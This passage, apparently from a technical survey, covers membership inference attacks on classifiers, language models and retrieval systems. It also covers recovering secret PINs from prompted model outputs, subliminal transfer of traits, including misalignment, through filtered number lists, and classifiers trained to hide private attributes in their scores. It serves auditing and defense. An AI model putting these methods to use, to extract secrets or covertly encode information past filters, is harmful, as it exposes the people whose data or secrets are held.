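The original classifier's average loss was 71 times as high on new photographs as on its training photographs. Its accuracy was only about six percentage points lower on the new ones, so accuracy alone would not have revealed how exposed the classifier was. With both improvements, the average loss was only 1.36 times as high on new photographs as on training photographs. A developer can compute this ratio in minutes without running any attack.

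### Pretrained and fine-tuned language models

LiRA takes a lot of computation for language models, because each shadow model requires another training run. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2 on text from C4, a large collection of web pages. The models had 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and each attack used 128 shadow models. In the realistic setting, training made one pass over each model's data, and larger models were trained on more data.

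The attack beat chance at every model size, with AUCs ranging from 0.547 for the model with 489 million parameters to 0.699 for the one with 85 million. The largest model scored 0.553. The larger models also had more training data, so these scores don't show that larger models are safer. When every model trained on the same 8.3 million texts, the attack worked better on the larger ones. Repeated training on the same data also raised the AUC, from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten for a model with 140 million parameters.

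Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller collection, exposes records much more. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) present an attack that needs no shadow models, only the fine-tuned model's log-probabilities and the original model. It looks at the positions in a text where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong. At each one, it measures how much fine-tuning raised or lowered the log-probability of the correct token. If P is the sum of the rises and N the sum of the falls, the score is

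EZ = P / N

If the changes at three such positions are +0.8, +0.5 and −0.2, then P = 1.3, N = 0.2 and EZ = 6.5.

Wrong guesses are informative because training pushes up the correct token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A token with a probability of 0.1 gets a push of 0.9, while one with a probability of 0.95 gets only 0.05. On Wikipedia text, fine-tuning GPT-2 moved the correct token up the model's ranking at 69% of the positions it guessed wrong in members and 52% in non-members. Where the model's guess was right, the figures were 32% and 28%.

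At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack found 66.3% of members in this test, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier attack that Ilić and colleagues tried. They did not run LiRA with a full set of shadow models, so the results don't show that the new attack is stronger than LiRA.

The fine-tuning method made an even bigger difference. On news articles, the attack found 82.6% of members when all of GPT-2's weights were trained, but only 1.5% with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%. The researchers tried only one LoRA setting, and a model that learned less from the articles would probably leak less about them.

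These three studies mostly measured different situations, so they seem to disagree about how serious the threat is. Ilić and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 10,000 texts three times each, so each text had a large influence on the weights. Hayes and colleagues trained their models on millions of texts, once each. Jebreel and colleagues tested classifiers trained many times over on 25,000 photographs, but with measures that stop a model from fitting individual photographs too closely. Leakage is probably greatest from a model whose weights were all fine-tuned repeatedly on a small private collection, so an auditor should test such a model first.

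### How often a positive result is right

The chance that a positive result is correct also depends on π, the share of candidates that really are members:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

If half of 100,000 candidates are members, a test with a true-positive rate of 1% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags 500 members and 50 non-members, so 91% of its positive results are right. If only one in a hundred is a member, it flags 10 members and 99 non-members, so about 9% are right. In both cases, a positive result multiplies the odds of membership by ten, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 10 to 99.

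The table applies the formula to published results, all at a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

| Model under attack | Attack | True-positive rate | Precision if half are members | Precision if 1 in 100 is a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier, original training | LiRA | 10.27% | 99% | 51% |
| Same, with measures against overfitting | LiRA | 2.72% | 96% | 22% |
| Same, with pretraining as well | LiRA | 0.52% | 84% | 5% |
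| GPT-2, all weights fine-tuned on Wikipedia | EZ | 14.0% | 99% | 59% |
| Llama 2 7B, all weights fine-tuned on news | EZ | 98.1% | 99.9% | 91% |
| Llama 2 7B, LoRA on news | EZ | 4.3% | 98% | 30% |

Membership tests are even less reliable on pretrained models. Half of the texts that Hayes and colleagues tested were members. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members. If only one in a hundred of the tested texts had been members, about 2.4% of the texts above the same threshold would have been members.

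### Ways a test can mislead

Some published membership results for large language models reflect differences between the texts rather than whether the model was trained on them. Researchers often use texts from before the model's training cutoff as members and newer texts as non-members. Newer texts mention newer events and products, so a test can separate the two groups without detecting membership. Differences in style or formatting have the same effect. Hayes and colleagues report that tests using this date split have given AUCs of about 0.8, while the same kinds of attack often barely beat guessing when members and non-members come from the same source.

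A simple control is to train a classifier to separate members from non-members using the texts alone, without any output from the model. If the classifier does as well as the membership test, the test's result is no evidence of a leak. A better design is to draw members and non-members at random from one collection before training the model.

Duplicates make "non-member" ambiguous. If 50 websites carry the same news agency report and the auditor holds out one copy, the model still trains on the other 49. A loss test may then label the held-out copy a member, and this is scored as an error. With LiRA, the models trained "without" the report were also trained on copies of it, so the two Gaussians nearly coincide and the test misses the leak. The auditor should group near-identical records before splitting the data and keep each group on one side of the split.

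Another common mistake is to set the threshold on the same records used to measure the error rate. Jebreel and colleagues show the effect at a nominal false-positive rate of 0.001%. Each CIFAR-10 model had about 25,000 non-members, so this rate allowed less than one false positive. The threshold therefore had to be above every non-member's score, which produced no false positives and a precision of 100%. But zero errors in 25,000 trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.012%, twelve times the nominal rate.

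A real attacker would have to set the threshold using shadow models. When Jebreel and colleagues did this for the classifier with measures against overfitting, average precision fell to 66.5% when one candidate in a hundred was a member. The average false-positive rate was 0.033%, or 33 times the target. A single model could explain this, since one in 256 with a false-positive rate of about 7.5% would produce both that average and the reported spread. The single-variance version of LiRA was more dependable, with a false-positive rate of 0.002% and an average precision of 80%. Thresholds from shadow models can therefore work, but an attacker can't tell whether they will fail on a particular target.

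Results for individual records also vary between runs. Jebreel and colleagues repeated the whole experiment twelve times with different random seeds. LiRA flagged 4,833 photographs in at least one run, but only 367 in all twelve. The ranking of all photographs by score was more stable, with an average correlation of 0.83 between runs. A developer who wants to protect the most exposed records should therefore choose a generous share from the top of a ranking, preferably one averaged over several runs.

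Finally, the test set has to be large enough to measure the reported error rate. A false-positive rate of 0.1% is one record out of 1,000 non-members and ten out of 10,000, and even ten gives only a rough estimate.

### What a positive result can prove about training data

Suppose a novelist suspects that a company trained a language model on an unpublished manuscript. A high membership score is weak evidence unless the novelist knows how often manuscripts that weren't used would score as high. LiRA estimates this rate from shadow models trained without the manuscript, but nobody outside the company can retrain a commercial model that way. Comparing the score with those of other manuscripts that weren't used helps only if they are as predictable as this one, which is hard to establish.

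Even a reliable positive result shows only that the text, or something very close to it, was in the training data. It doesn't show where the developer got the text, which may have come from a long excerpt in a review, for example.

Membership also doesn't mean that the model can reproduce the text. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 members that LiRA had identified. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and measured how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even the easiest one to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

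Data owners can get much better evidence by planning ahead. The owner writes 1,000 versions of a sentence that differ only in an arbitrary detail, such as a made-up reference number, then picks one at random and publishes only that one. After the model is released, the owner compares the probabilities it assigns to all 1,000. If the published version did not affect the model, it has a one in 1,000 chance of getting the highest probability, so the owner knows the false-positive rate without using shadow models. The test requires access to the model's probabilities, and the detail may have to appear many times in the training data before the model learns it.

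A negative result is usually weak evidence that a record was not used. A test with a true-positive rate of 1%, for example, misses 99% of the records that were in the training data. Only a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the trained model, covers attacks that nobody has tried yet.

### Documents supplied at run time

Many chat systems also answer from a private collection of documents, an approach called retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches the collection for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's prompt. Here, membership inference means testing whether a particular document is in the collection. This is usually easier than testing whether a document was in the training data, because the prompt contains the document's text when the model answers.

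In *Five Queries Are Enough*, Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who has the document but sees only the system's replies. A language model writes five detailed questions about the document, and the attacker starts each with a short summary so that the search is likely to find the document. A reply gains a point if a second model judges that the document implies any of its sentences, and loses a point if it contains a refusal such as "I don't know". The membership score is the average over the five replies.

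With Microsoft's Phi-4 writing the answers, the attack reached an AUC of 0.991 on a collection of scientific papers and found 90.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. On papers about COVID-19, the figures were 0.893 and 70.9%. With the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, the attack found only 31% to 34% of members across three collections. Even for the best of these results, if one candidate in a hundred is in the collection, only about 48% of positive results are correct.

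An earlier attack that uses yes-or-no questions had an AUC of 0.915 on the same scientific papers but detected no members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Nguyen and colleagues limited it to five questions, although it was designed for about 30. Five answers allow few different scores, so more than 1% of non-members probably tied for the highest score, and any threshold low enough to detect members would have exceeded the 1% limit.

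Similar documents are the main source of error. If the collection holds another paper on the same experiment, the system may answer every question correctly without the target document. *DCMI* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) found that documents inside and outside the collection were easy to separate when the system retrieved one document per question, but overlapped heavily when it retrieved four. Its attack queries the system on whether a text is correct, repeats the query with a slightly altered version, and subtracts the second result from the first. The difference should be larger if the system holds the exact text. The attack reached an AUC of 0.974 in the laboratory, with access to output probabilities and part of the collection, but its success rate on real platforms was at most 74%. *E-MIA* (Guan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses exam questions about details that are hard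 to guess, such as dates, thresholds and section numbers.

Worked examples in a prompt can leak in the same way. Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, study a service that answers questions about a passage the user supplies. To improve its answers, the service searches a private collection of examples, each containing a passage, a question and the correct answer, and adds the most similar one to the prompt. The attacker sends the question with only the opening words of the passage, then with longer and longer openings. If the model answers correctly before it has enough text to do so, the answer probably came from the private example. The score divides each reply's similarity to the true answer by the number of words sent, then adds up the results, so early correct answers count most.

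On news articles with Gemma 1.1 2B, this attack had an AUC of 0.887 and found 26.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. The attacker had only a paraphrase of each article. Using every possible opening takes one query per word. With only the first 10% of the openings, AUC fell to 0.798, but the attack still found 19.7% of members.

Kulkarni and colleagues ran every query twice, once with its example in the collection and once without. Members and non-members were the same texts, so differences in date, style or difficulty could not affect the result. Anyone auditing a retrieval system can easily copy this design because adding or removing a document takes seconds, whereas LiRA requires training new models. The auditor adds a random half of several hundred test documents to a copy of the collection, runs the attack on all of them, then swaps the halves and runs it again. The false-positive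 rate then includes correct answers that the system got from similar documents or from the language model's training.

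## Checking unrelated outputs for traces of hidden context or traits

A retrieval system leaks most when someone asks about a document it holds, but in subliminal leakage, a secret in the prompt affects replies about other topics. This leakage is unintended and happens while the model is in use.

Two other channels can look much like leakage from the outside. In subliminal learning, a model trains on another model's outputs and acquires one of its traits, although the outputs never mention the trait. A developer can also deliberately train a model to encode a private attribute of the input in ordinary-looking scores. An auditor can detect leakage by scoring replies with the model's own probabilities. Detecting subliminal learning usually requires training a student model on the data, and detecting a deliberate code requires inputs whose private attributes are already known.

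### Scoring a list under every candidate PIN

In the PIN experiment, Bhardwaj and colleagues scored lists of ten random even numbers that Qwen3-8B wrote with a secret PIN in its system prompt. The attacker takes a finished list, puts a candidate PIN s into the same prompt, and computes the average log-probability of the list's T tokens:

ℓ(y; s) = (1/T) Σ_t log P(y_t | prompt with s, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

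The attacker repeats this for every candidate and picks the one with the highest score. If there are several lists, the attacker adds up their scores.

Suppose a list has 50 tokens, and its average log-probability per token is −2.10 with one PIN and −2.12 with another. The total difference is 50 × 0.02 = 1, so the list is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as probable under the first PIN, which is weak evidence for it. But if 20 lists have the same average difference, together they are e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times as probable under the first PIN.

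The researchers first tested four PINs and a prompt with no PIN, with 50 lists for each condition. The attack identified the condition for 193 of the 250 lists (77.2%), compared with 20% by chance. By Fano's inequality, the lists revealed an average of at least about 1.1 bits each about the condition.

Copying explains little of this accuracy. Only about 2% of the lists contained the PIN, and accuracy stayed above 73% after the researchers removed every list with the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number that differed from it in one digit. Copying matters more in some other tasks. When the researchers asked for made-up API identifiers, accuracy was 81.2%, but about 56% of the replies contained the PIN.

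The four PINs were 1234, 4321, 8675 and 3141. Some of these are very familiar patterns, so they may not be typical. A harder test used 50 new PINs, about 20 filtered lists for each, and all 10,000 possible PINs as candidates. Scoring every candidate on every list would have taken 200,000 runs of the model per PIN, so the attack searched for a shortlist of 250 to 320 candidates and scored only those. It recovered 24 of the 50 PINs exactly (48%, 95% confidence interval 35% to 61%). The right PIN was among the top five guesses for 36 and among the top ten for 42. In four of the failures, the search never shortlisted the right PIN, so a more thorough search might have done better.

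Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of about 5.4 bits for each set of 20 lists, but it ignores near misses. The ranks give a tighter bound. Imagine telling the attacker whether the right PIN is their first guess, one of the next four, one of the five after that, or lower. At the observed rates, this takes 1.79 bits on average. Naming the PIN within its group takes another

0.24 × log₂ 4 + 0.12 × log₂ 5 + 0.16 × log₂ 9,990 ≈ 2.88 bits

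The lists therefore provided at least 13.29 − 1.79 − 2.88 ≈ 8.6 of the 13.29 bits in a random PIN, if the rates for these 50 PINs are typical.

### When the leak shrinks or disappears

Stronger secrecy instructions reduced the leak but did not stop it. In a new run of the five-way test, accuracy was 79.2% with the original instruction. It fell to 60.0% when the model was told not to let the password affect the numbers, 50.4% when told to act as if there were no password, and 44.0% when warned of a leakage audit. Even at 44.0%, Fano's inequality implies that each list leaks at least 0.2 bits, and an attacker can make up for a weaker signal by collecting more lists.

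The leak disappeared when the replies hardly varied. When the researchers asked for numbers from 1 to 10, the model gave nearly the same list under every condition, and accuracy was exactly 20%. An output can't carry more information than its entropy, and a nearly constant reply has almost none. Ten random even numbers below 10,000 can have about 123 bits of entropy, which is more than enough to carry traces of a PIN.

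The attack also worked on other models, but less well. When each model scored its own lists, accuracy at distinguishing six PINs and a no-PIN condition was 68.6% for Qwen3-8B, 59.1% for Phi-3.5-Mini and 44.3% for OLMo-2-7B, compared with 14.3% by chance. Searching all 10,000 candidates recovered one of six PINs from Phi and none from OLMo. Phi and OLMo were also poor at scoring Qwen's lists, so an attacker without Qwen's weights would need a much better substitute. The study doesn't show whether an attacker could do the same to a closed model by estimating its probabilities from many replies. It also covers only numeric secrets and mostly numeric replies.

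The researchers also tried adding random noise to the logits of the 22 tokens that Qwen uses to write numbers. The attack recovered four of six PINs without noise, one with noise of standard deviation 2, and none with noise of standard deviation 4. But the runs without noise used 16-bit weights and the runs with noise used 8-bit weights, so the noise may not be the only cause of the drop. The main experiment, which used 8-bit weights without noise, recovered 48% of PINs. At that rate, the attack would recover at most one of six PINs about 13% of the time by chance, and none about 2% of the time, so the result with the stronger noise is better evidence that noise hinders the attack. The attack also scored the lists as if there were no noise, and an attacker who allowed for it might do better.

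### How a trait passes through training data

Cloud and colleagues first described subliminal learning in 2025. They give a teacher model a preference, either with a system prompt such as "You love owls" or by fine-tuning. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, and the researchers discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. They then fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the original model, on the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it says "owl" much more often than before.

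According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but in the downloadable model Qwen2.5-7B they found it for only four animals: cat, penguin, panda and phoenix. They also transmitted traits, including misalignment (a tendency towards harmful behaviour), through computer code and written-out reasoning. The effect mostly requires the teacher and student models to have started from the same weights.

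Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why shared weights matter. If a student trains on a teacher's output, one small enough step of gradient descent moves its weights towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about. The idea is easiest to see for a student that minimises squared error. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount δ. For a given input, their outputs then differ by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. A step of size η changes the student's weights by about ηJᵀJδ. The component of this change in the direction of δ is proportional to

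δᵀJᵀJδ = ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves toward the teacher or, at worst, neither toward nor away from it. If the two models started from unrelated weights, δ is large and the approximation fails. The argument also doesn't directly cover a teacher that differs from the student only in its system prompt, because the two have the same weights.

### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed several accounts of how number lists can carry a preference for owls:

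| Explanation | What carries the trait | Main evidence for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entanglement | Pairs of unrelated tokens, such as "owl" and "087", whose probabilities rise together | Promoting certain numbers makes certain animals more likely, and the reverse | The effect survives without these tokens |
| Log-linearity | Many examples that each correlate weakly with the trait | Carefully selected ordinary text can transmit a trait | Number lists rarely work across models |
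| Steering-vector distillation | One direction in the hidden states | Removing the direction from the teacher removes nearly all of the effect | Another study could not find it in students of prompted teachers |
| Non-semantic distillation | Accidental connections in the shared weights | Adding noise to the weights strengthens the effect | Related traits often transfer together |

In 2025, Zur and colleagues proposed token entanglement, in which raising the logit of one token also tends to raise those of some unrelated tokens, because a model computes logits for a huge vocabulary from a much smaller hidden state. A teacher model that is more likely to output "owl" would then also be more likely to output "087", and training a student model on "087" would make it more likely to output "owl".

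Schrodi and colleagues found that students still acquired the trait when the training data contained no entangled tokens. They located the signal in "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. When they left these positions out of training, students no longer acquired the trait. This does not show how the signal changes the student.

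Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a more general account. Syla and Li (2026) derive it step by step in lecture notes of the same title. The starting assumption is that the log-probability of a reply r to a request p, given a system prompt s, is roughly the product of two vectors:

log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

Subtracting the same expression without a system prompt gives

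log P(r | p, s) − log P(r | p) ≈ (φ(s) − φ(∅)) · ψ(p, r)

The first factor on the right is the direction in which the prompt "You love owls" shifts the model, and the second depends on the training example. When the teacher writes the replies, the average of the left side is a KL divergence, so it is positive. The examples therefore align slightly with the owl direction on average, and fine-tuning on them moves the student in that direction. The PIN attack uses the same shift in log-probability, but to compare candidate prompts instead of to train a student.

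Tiny correlations can add up to a large effect. Suppose each example contributes 0.01 in the owl direction and a random +1 or −1 in some unrelated direction. After 10,000 examples, the owl total is 100, and the unrelated total is typically also about 100. After a million, the owl total is 10,000 and the unrelated total about 1,000.

Aden-Ali and colleagues gave a student model new traits without having a teacher write its training data. They started with an ordinary preference dataset, which pairs a preferred and a rejected reply to each request. They kept the examples in which adding a system prompt, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish, most increased a model's probability of giving the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. A student trained on these English examples, without the system prompt, answered in Spanish. The method also worked for animal preferences and an "evil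 ruler" persona, and it transferred between model families.

This seems to conflict with the finding that teacher and student must share their starting weights. But Syla and Li point out that the theory treats ψ as roughly the same in every model. This approximation may work well for ordinary text, which different models interpret similarly, but poorly for random numbers.

A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) compares the average change in the teacher's hidden state when it is given a cat prompt instead of a neutral one with the average change that fine-tuning produces in the student's hidden state. The two vectors became increasingly aligned during training. In students trained on neutral number lists, the alignment stayed at about 0.1.

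They then tested whether the vector causes the effect. When they removed the vector from the teacher's hidden states but kept the cat prompt, the resulting lists transmitted almost none of the preference. When they steered the teacher with the vector and left out the cat prompt, the lists transmitted the preference. In the finished student, undoing the change along the student's vector removed over half of the trait, so the vector explains much but not all of the effect. Across 16 animals, steering strength also predicted how well a preference transferred (correlation 0.75), and preferences for the four animals that steering couldn't promote did not transfer.

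*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) tests whether the connection between animals and numbers is meaningful. For example, a cat prompt might produce more nines because people say cats have nine lives. If meaningful associations carry the signal, adding random noise to the weights should weaken it. If accidental connections carry it, noise should strengthen it by creating more of them. Hadley and Gultepe added the same noise to the teacher and the student, and the effect became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. This favours accidental connections, but they tried only one version of the test, and the result doesn't show what carries the signal in models without added noise.

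Hadley and Gultepe's other results partly contradict those of Blank and colleagues. Students of steered teachers came to imitate the steering vector, but students of prompted teachers showed no such pattern. The two studies defined the vector differently. Blank and colleagues compared a cat prompt with a neutral one, whereas Hadley and Gultepe compared the request "Tell me about cats" with similar requests about other animals. A prompted student could therefore match one vector and not the other. The different definitions less easily explain the result of a second test, in which Hadley and Gultepe froze the student's weights and trained only a steering vector at one layer. This transmitted the preference from steered teachers but not from prompted ones. The studies mostly used different models, so the disagreement is unresolved.

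*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) provides evidence on several of these accounts. Zhao and Zhong trained students on data from 30 teachers per category, such as colours or cities, and measured how much each student's probability rose for every trait in the category. Related traits tended to rise together. Across 12 settings, measures based on entangled tokens had correlations with this pattern ranging from −0.13 to 0.44. The effect of steering the student with the teacher's prompt vector correlated much more strongly, from 0.35 to 0.81.

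The clusters are evidence against a strong version of the non-semantic account, in which prompts about lions and tigers need not produce similar data. They are consistent with a weaker version, because similar prompts produce similar hidden states, which could shift the numbers in similar ways even if the link between any given animal and number is accidental.

### Checking a student for an acquired trait

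An auditor who asks only about the suspected trait may miss the effect. In 75.3% of Zhao and Zhong's 900 comparisons, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. If the teacher preferred emerald, for example, the student could gain more for "green" than for "emerald". It is therefore better to measure changes in log-probability for a set of related answers.

The system prompt matters even more. Nief and colleagues trained a student on lists from a teacher that preferred wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt. With the same prompt at test time, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of replies. With an empty prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%. In another case, the rate was 97.9% with the system prompt used in training and 0.9% with a different one.

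The training method also affects the result. In LoRA, a setting called the rank determines how many independent directions the added weights can use. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks (8 for cats, 64 for eagles) and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer when they trained all the weights, or when they used plain gradient descent instead of the more common optimiser Adam. They could not reproduce a concurrent study that found transfer with plain gradient descent. Results also differ for the same model. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe's prompted teachers raised preference for the target animal to almost 100% in Llama 3.1 8B.

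A negative result therefore applies only to the training setup and prompts the auditor tried. At a minimum, the auditor should train the student the way the developer will, test it with the system prompt from training, and compare it with a student trained on data from a neutral teacher.

### Finding the trait when nobody knows what it is

Cloud and colleagues had language models judge the number lists and also put examples in a model's prompt, but neither method identified the trait. Hadley and Gultepe found no sign of it in the original model's hidden states as it read the data. However, the gradients, which show how training on the data would change those states, pointed slightly towards the right animal's vector in Gemma when the teacher was steered. The signal was weaker in Llama, and the method failed in both models when the teacher was prompted. Even when it worked, the method needed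 a list of candidate animals to compare with.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* instead searches for a prompt that reflects the trait hidden in the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies traits by comparing the student's weight changes with directions for individual words, and doesn't need the training data.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, use several datasets from the same teacher, each for a different task. They fine-tune a separate student on each and record its weight change. Skills should vary from task to task, while the trait should appear in every student to about the same degree. The method therefore looks for a large average change with little variation:

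û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average weight change and S is the covariance matrix of the changes.

Suppose three students have trait components of 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 and skill components of 2, 6 and 10. The averages are 1 and 6, so the average change points mostly towards the skill. The variances are 0.02 and 10.67, and the covariance is zero. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and 0.56 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait.

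In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from a student trained on a tenth task. Where they measured task performance, they could remove enough of the direction to eliminate the animal preference without harming performance. A much larger change along the same direction made the student mention the animal when asked about unrelated subjects, which an auditor can use to discover an unknown trait.

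The method always returns some direction, even if there is no trait, so an auditor has to check what the direction does. The method also needs several datasets from the same teacher. The researchers tested it only on animal preferences, with one model and one LoRA rank. A trait that appears only under certain conditions might not show up consistently enough to find.

### Scores trained to carry a private attribute

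Subliminal leakage and subliminal learning can happen by accident, but *Honest-but-Curious Nets* (Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz, 2021) studies a provider who builds a leak on purpose. A user runs the provider's classifier on their own device and sends back only the scores. The classifier does its advertised job, but the provider has also trained it to encode a private attribute in the scores.

A model's score can convey other information besides its answer. In a smile detector, any probability above 0.5 means "smiling", so 0.75 and 0.95 give the same answer. The provider can use the difference in confidence to encode that other information.

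The researchers tested this on photographs of celebrities. The table shows how accurately the provider could infer an attribute from the two raw scores of a smile detector:

| Private attribute | Ordinary smile detector | Detector trained to leak | Its accuracy on smiles | Classifier trained only for the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth open | 79.6% | 93.4% | 91.8% | 93.4% |
| Male | 68.2% | 97.2% | 92.4% | 97.7% |
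| Heavy make-up | 61.0% | 88.6% | 92.1% | 88.9% |
| Wavy hair | 57.9% | 76.7% | 92.2% | 77.3% |

The ordinary detector was right about smiles 92.2% of the time, so accuracy on smiles reveals almost nothing about the code. From the leaking detectors' outputs, the provider could infer each attribute nearly as accurately as a classifier built for it. Sending a single probability instead of two raw scores reduced the leak only slightly. The provider could still correctly infer whether the person was male 96.0% of the time, and the detector was right about smiles 91.6% of the time.

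An outside tester can look for unusually uncertain scores, since encoding a private attribute in the scores tends to make them less decisive. In one test with age as the task and race as the private attribute, the scores had an average entropy of 0.48 bits for an ordinary classifier and 0.76 bits for a leaking one. But the provider can train the classifier to avoid this sign. Another leaking classifier had an entropy of only 0.26 bits and still revealed race with 83.9% accuracy.

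A better test is to run the classifier on photographs with known attributes and train a probe to predict those attributes from the scores. The right baseline is how well the correct answer alone predicts the attribute. In the training photographs, 77.5% of guesses are right if one assumes that everyone who smiles has an open mouth and nobody else does. A probe accuracy of 79.6%, as with the ordinary detector, is therefore little cause for concern, but 93.4% is. The probe can't show whether the provider intended the leak, and it covers only the attributes the tester thought to label.

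The code can also spread to other models. Malekzadeh and colleagues trained a student half the teacher's size to copy a leaking smile detector's probabilities on unlabelled photographs. The provider could infer whether a person was male with 91.6% accuracy from the student's scores and 92.7% from the teacher's. Unlike a preference passed on through number lists, this transfer didn't need identical models, because the code was in the scores the student learned to copy.

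### What a content filter can certify

A content filter can show that an output doesn't contain the strings or patterns it checks for, which is useful because models do sometimes copy secrets. But an output that passes can still reveal hidden information. The lists that revealed 24 of 50 PINs had all passed a filter for near copies. Egan and colleagues filtered their training data with fixed rules and with GPT-4.1, but the preference for whales still reached nearly 100% in a student trained on news summaries. A text filter can't check a classifier's scores, because they contain no text.

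A filter can itself leak a little information. Suppose a service blocks every list that contains the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number that differs from it in one digit. For a PIN with four different digits, that is 1 + 23 + 36 = 60 numbers. An attacker who knows the rule can rule out about 60 PINs for every number that gets through. If the 200 numbers in 20 lists were spread evenly, the attacker could rule out 1 − 0.994²⁰⁰ ≈ 70% of all PINs, which is about 1.7 bits of information about the PIN.

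An output reveals nothing about a secret only if its probabilities are the same whatever the secret is, and testing can't fully establish that. If the PIN attack scored exactly 20% on 250 varied lists, its true accuracy could still be as high as about 25%, and an attacker could combine many such lists.

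## Testing the claim that a model represents only what its task needs

Developers sometimes justify sharing a hidden state or a set of scores by saying that training leaves only task-relevant features in it. On this view, a smile detector has no reason to represent who is smiling, so its outputs can't give the person away. The claim can mean that irrelevant information is absent, that it is hard to read, or that the model doesn't use it. Each version needs its own test:

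| Version of the claim | How to test it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Change only the irrelevant property of an input and compare the outputs; attack the outputs with the strongest inverters available | Any attack that beats a guess based on the correct answer alone |
| Hard to read | Train a stated family of probes on a stated amount of data | A probe from that family that beats the same guess |
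| Unused | Remove or swap the property inside the model and watch the answer | An answer that changes more than it does after an unrelated edit of the same size |

A hidden state can contain information that the model doesn't use. When Nikolaou and colleagues put different passages in front of the lazy dog sentence, the last hidden state was different every time, but the next word was always "dog". Whether the model uses the information matters to an auditor who suspects a lending model of deciding by race, but not to a thief who copies hidden states.

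### The case for discarding

The theory behind the claim is the information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 1999. It defines the best representation Z of an input X, for predicting an answer Y, as the one that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z)

where β sets how much task information is worth. Splitting I(X;Z) into task and residual information turns this into

I(X;Z|Y) − (β − 1) I(Y;Z)

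so for any β above 1, the objective rewards task information and penalises residual information. Take the earlier example of 1,024,000 equally likely photographs in 1,000 classes, with β = 2. A perfectly accurate label scores 9.97 − 2 × 9.97 = −9.97, and the logits score 19.97 − 2 × 9.97 = 0.03. Lower is better, so the label wins by the logits' 10 residual bits.

Developers don't normally train networks on this objective. In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) argued that good networks should approach its optimum anyway, because a network has to compress its inputs to do well on new ones. They relied on a bound under which an estimate of the task information from n training examples can be too high by roughly K|Y|/√n, where |Y| is the number of possible answers and K ≈ 2^I(X;Z) is the effective number of different representations. Compression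 lowers K and tightens the bound. But a network can perform well even when the bound is loose. With two possible answers, 3,300 examples and a 10-bit representation, the expression comes to about 36 bits, although the task information can't exceed 1 bit.

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) then reported observing the compression. They trained small networks to sort 4,096 patterns of 12 binary digits into two classes, and estimated the information in each layer by dividing every neuron's activity into 30 bins. Information about the answer rose quickly, then information about the input fell slowly for most of training. They attributed the fall to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, and believed this compression largely explained why deep networks don't overfit.

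Neural collapse is stronger evidence, because it comes from full-sized image classifiers. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in 2020, after they kept training classifiers whose error on the training photographs had already reached zero. The final hidden states of each class drew together around their average, and the class averages spread out until they were about equally far apart. If the collapse were complete, a 1,000-class network would have only 1,000 different final hidden states, which could carry at most 9.97 bits, the same as a label.

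In practice the collapse is only approximate on the training photographs, and later researchers found it much weaker on new ones. Teterwak and colleagues' reconstructions also suggest that new photographs do not fully collapse, since photographs of one class would have identical logits if they all had the same final hidden state.

### How the measurement can create compression

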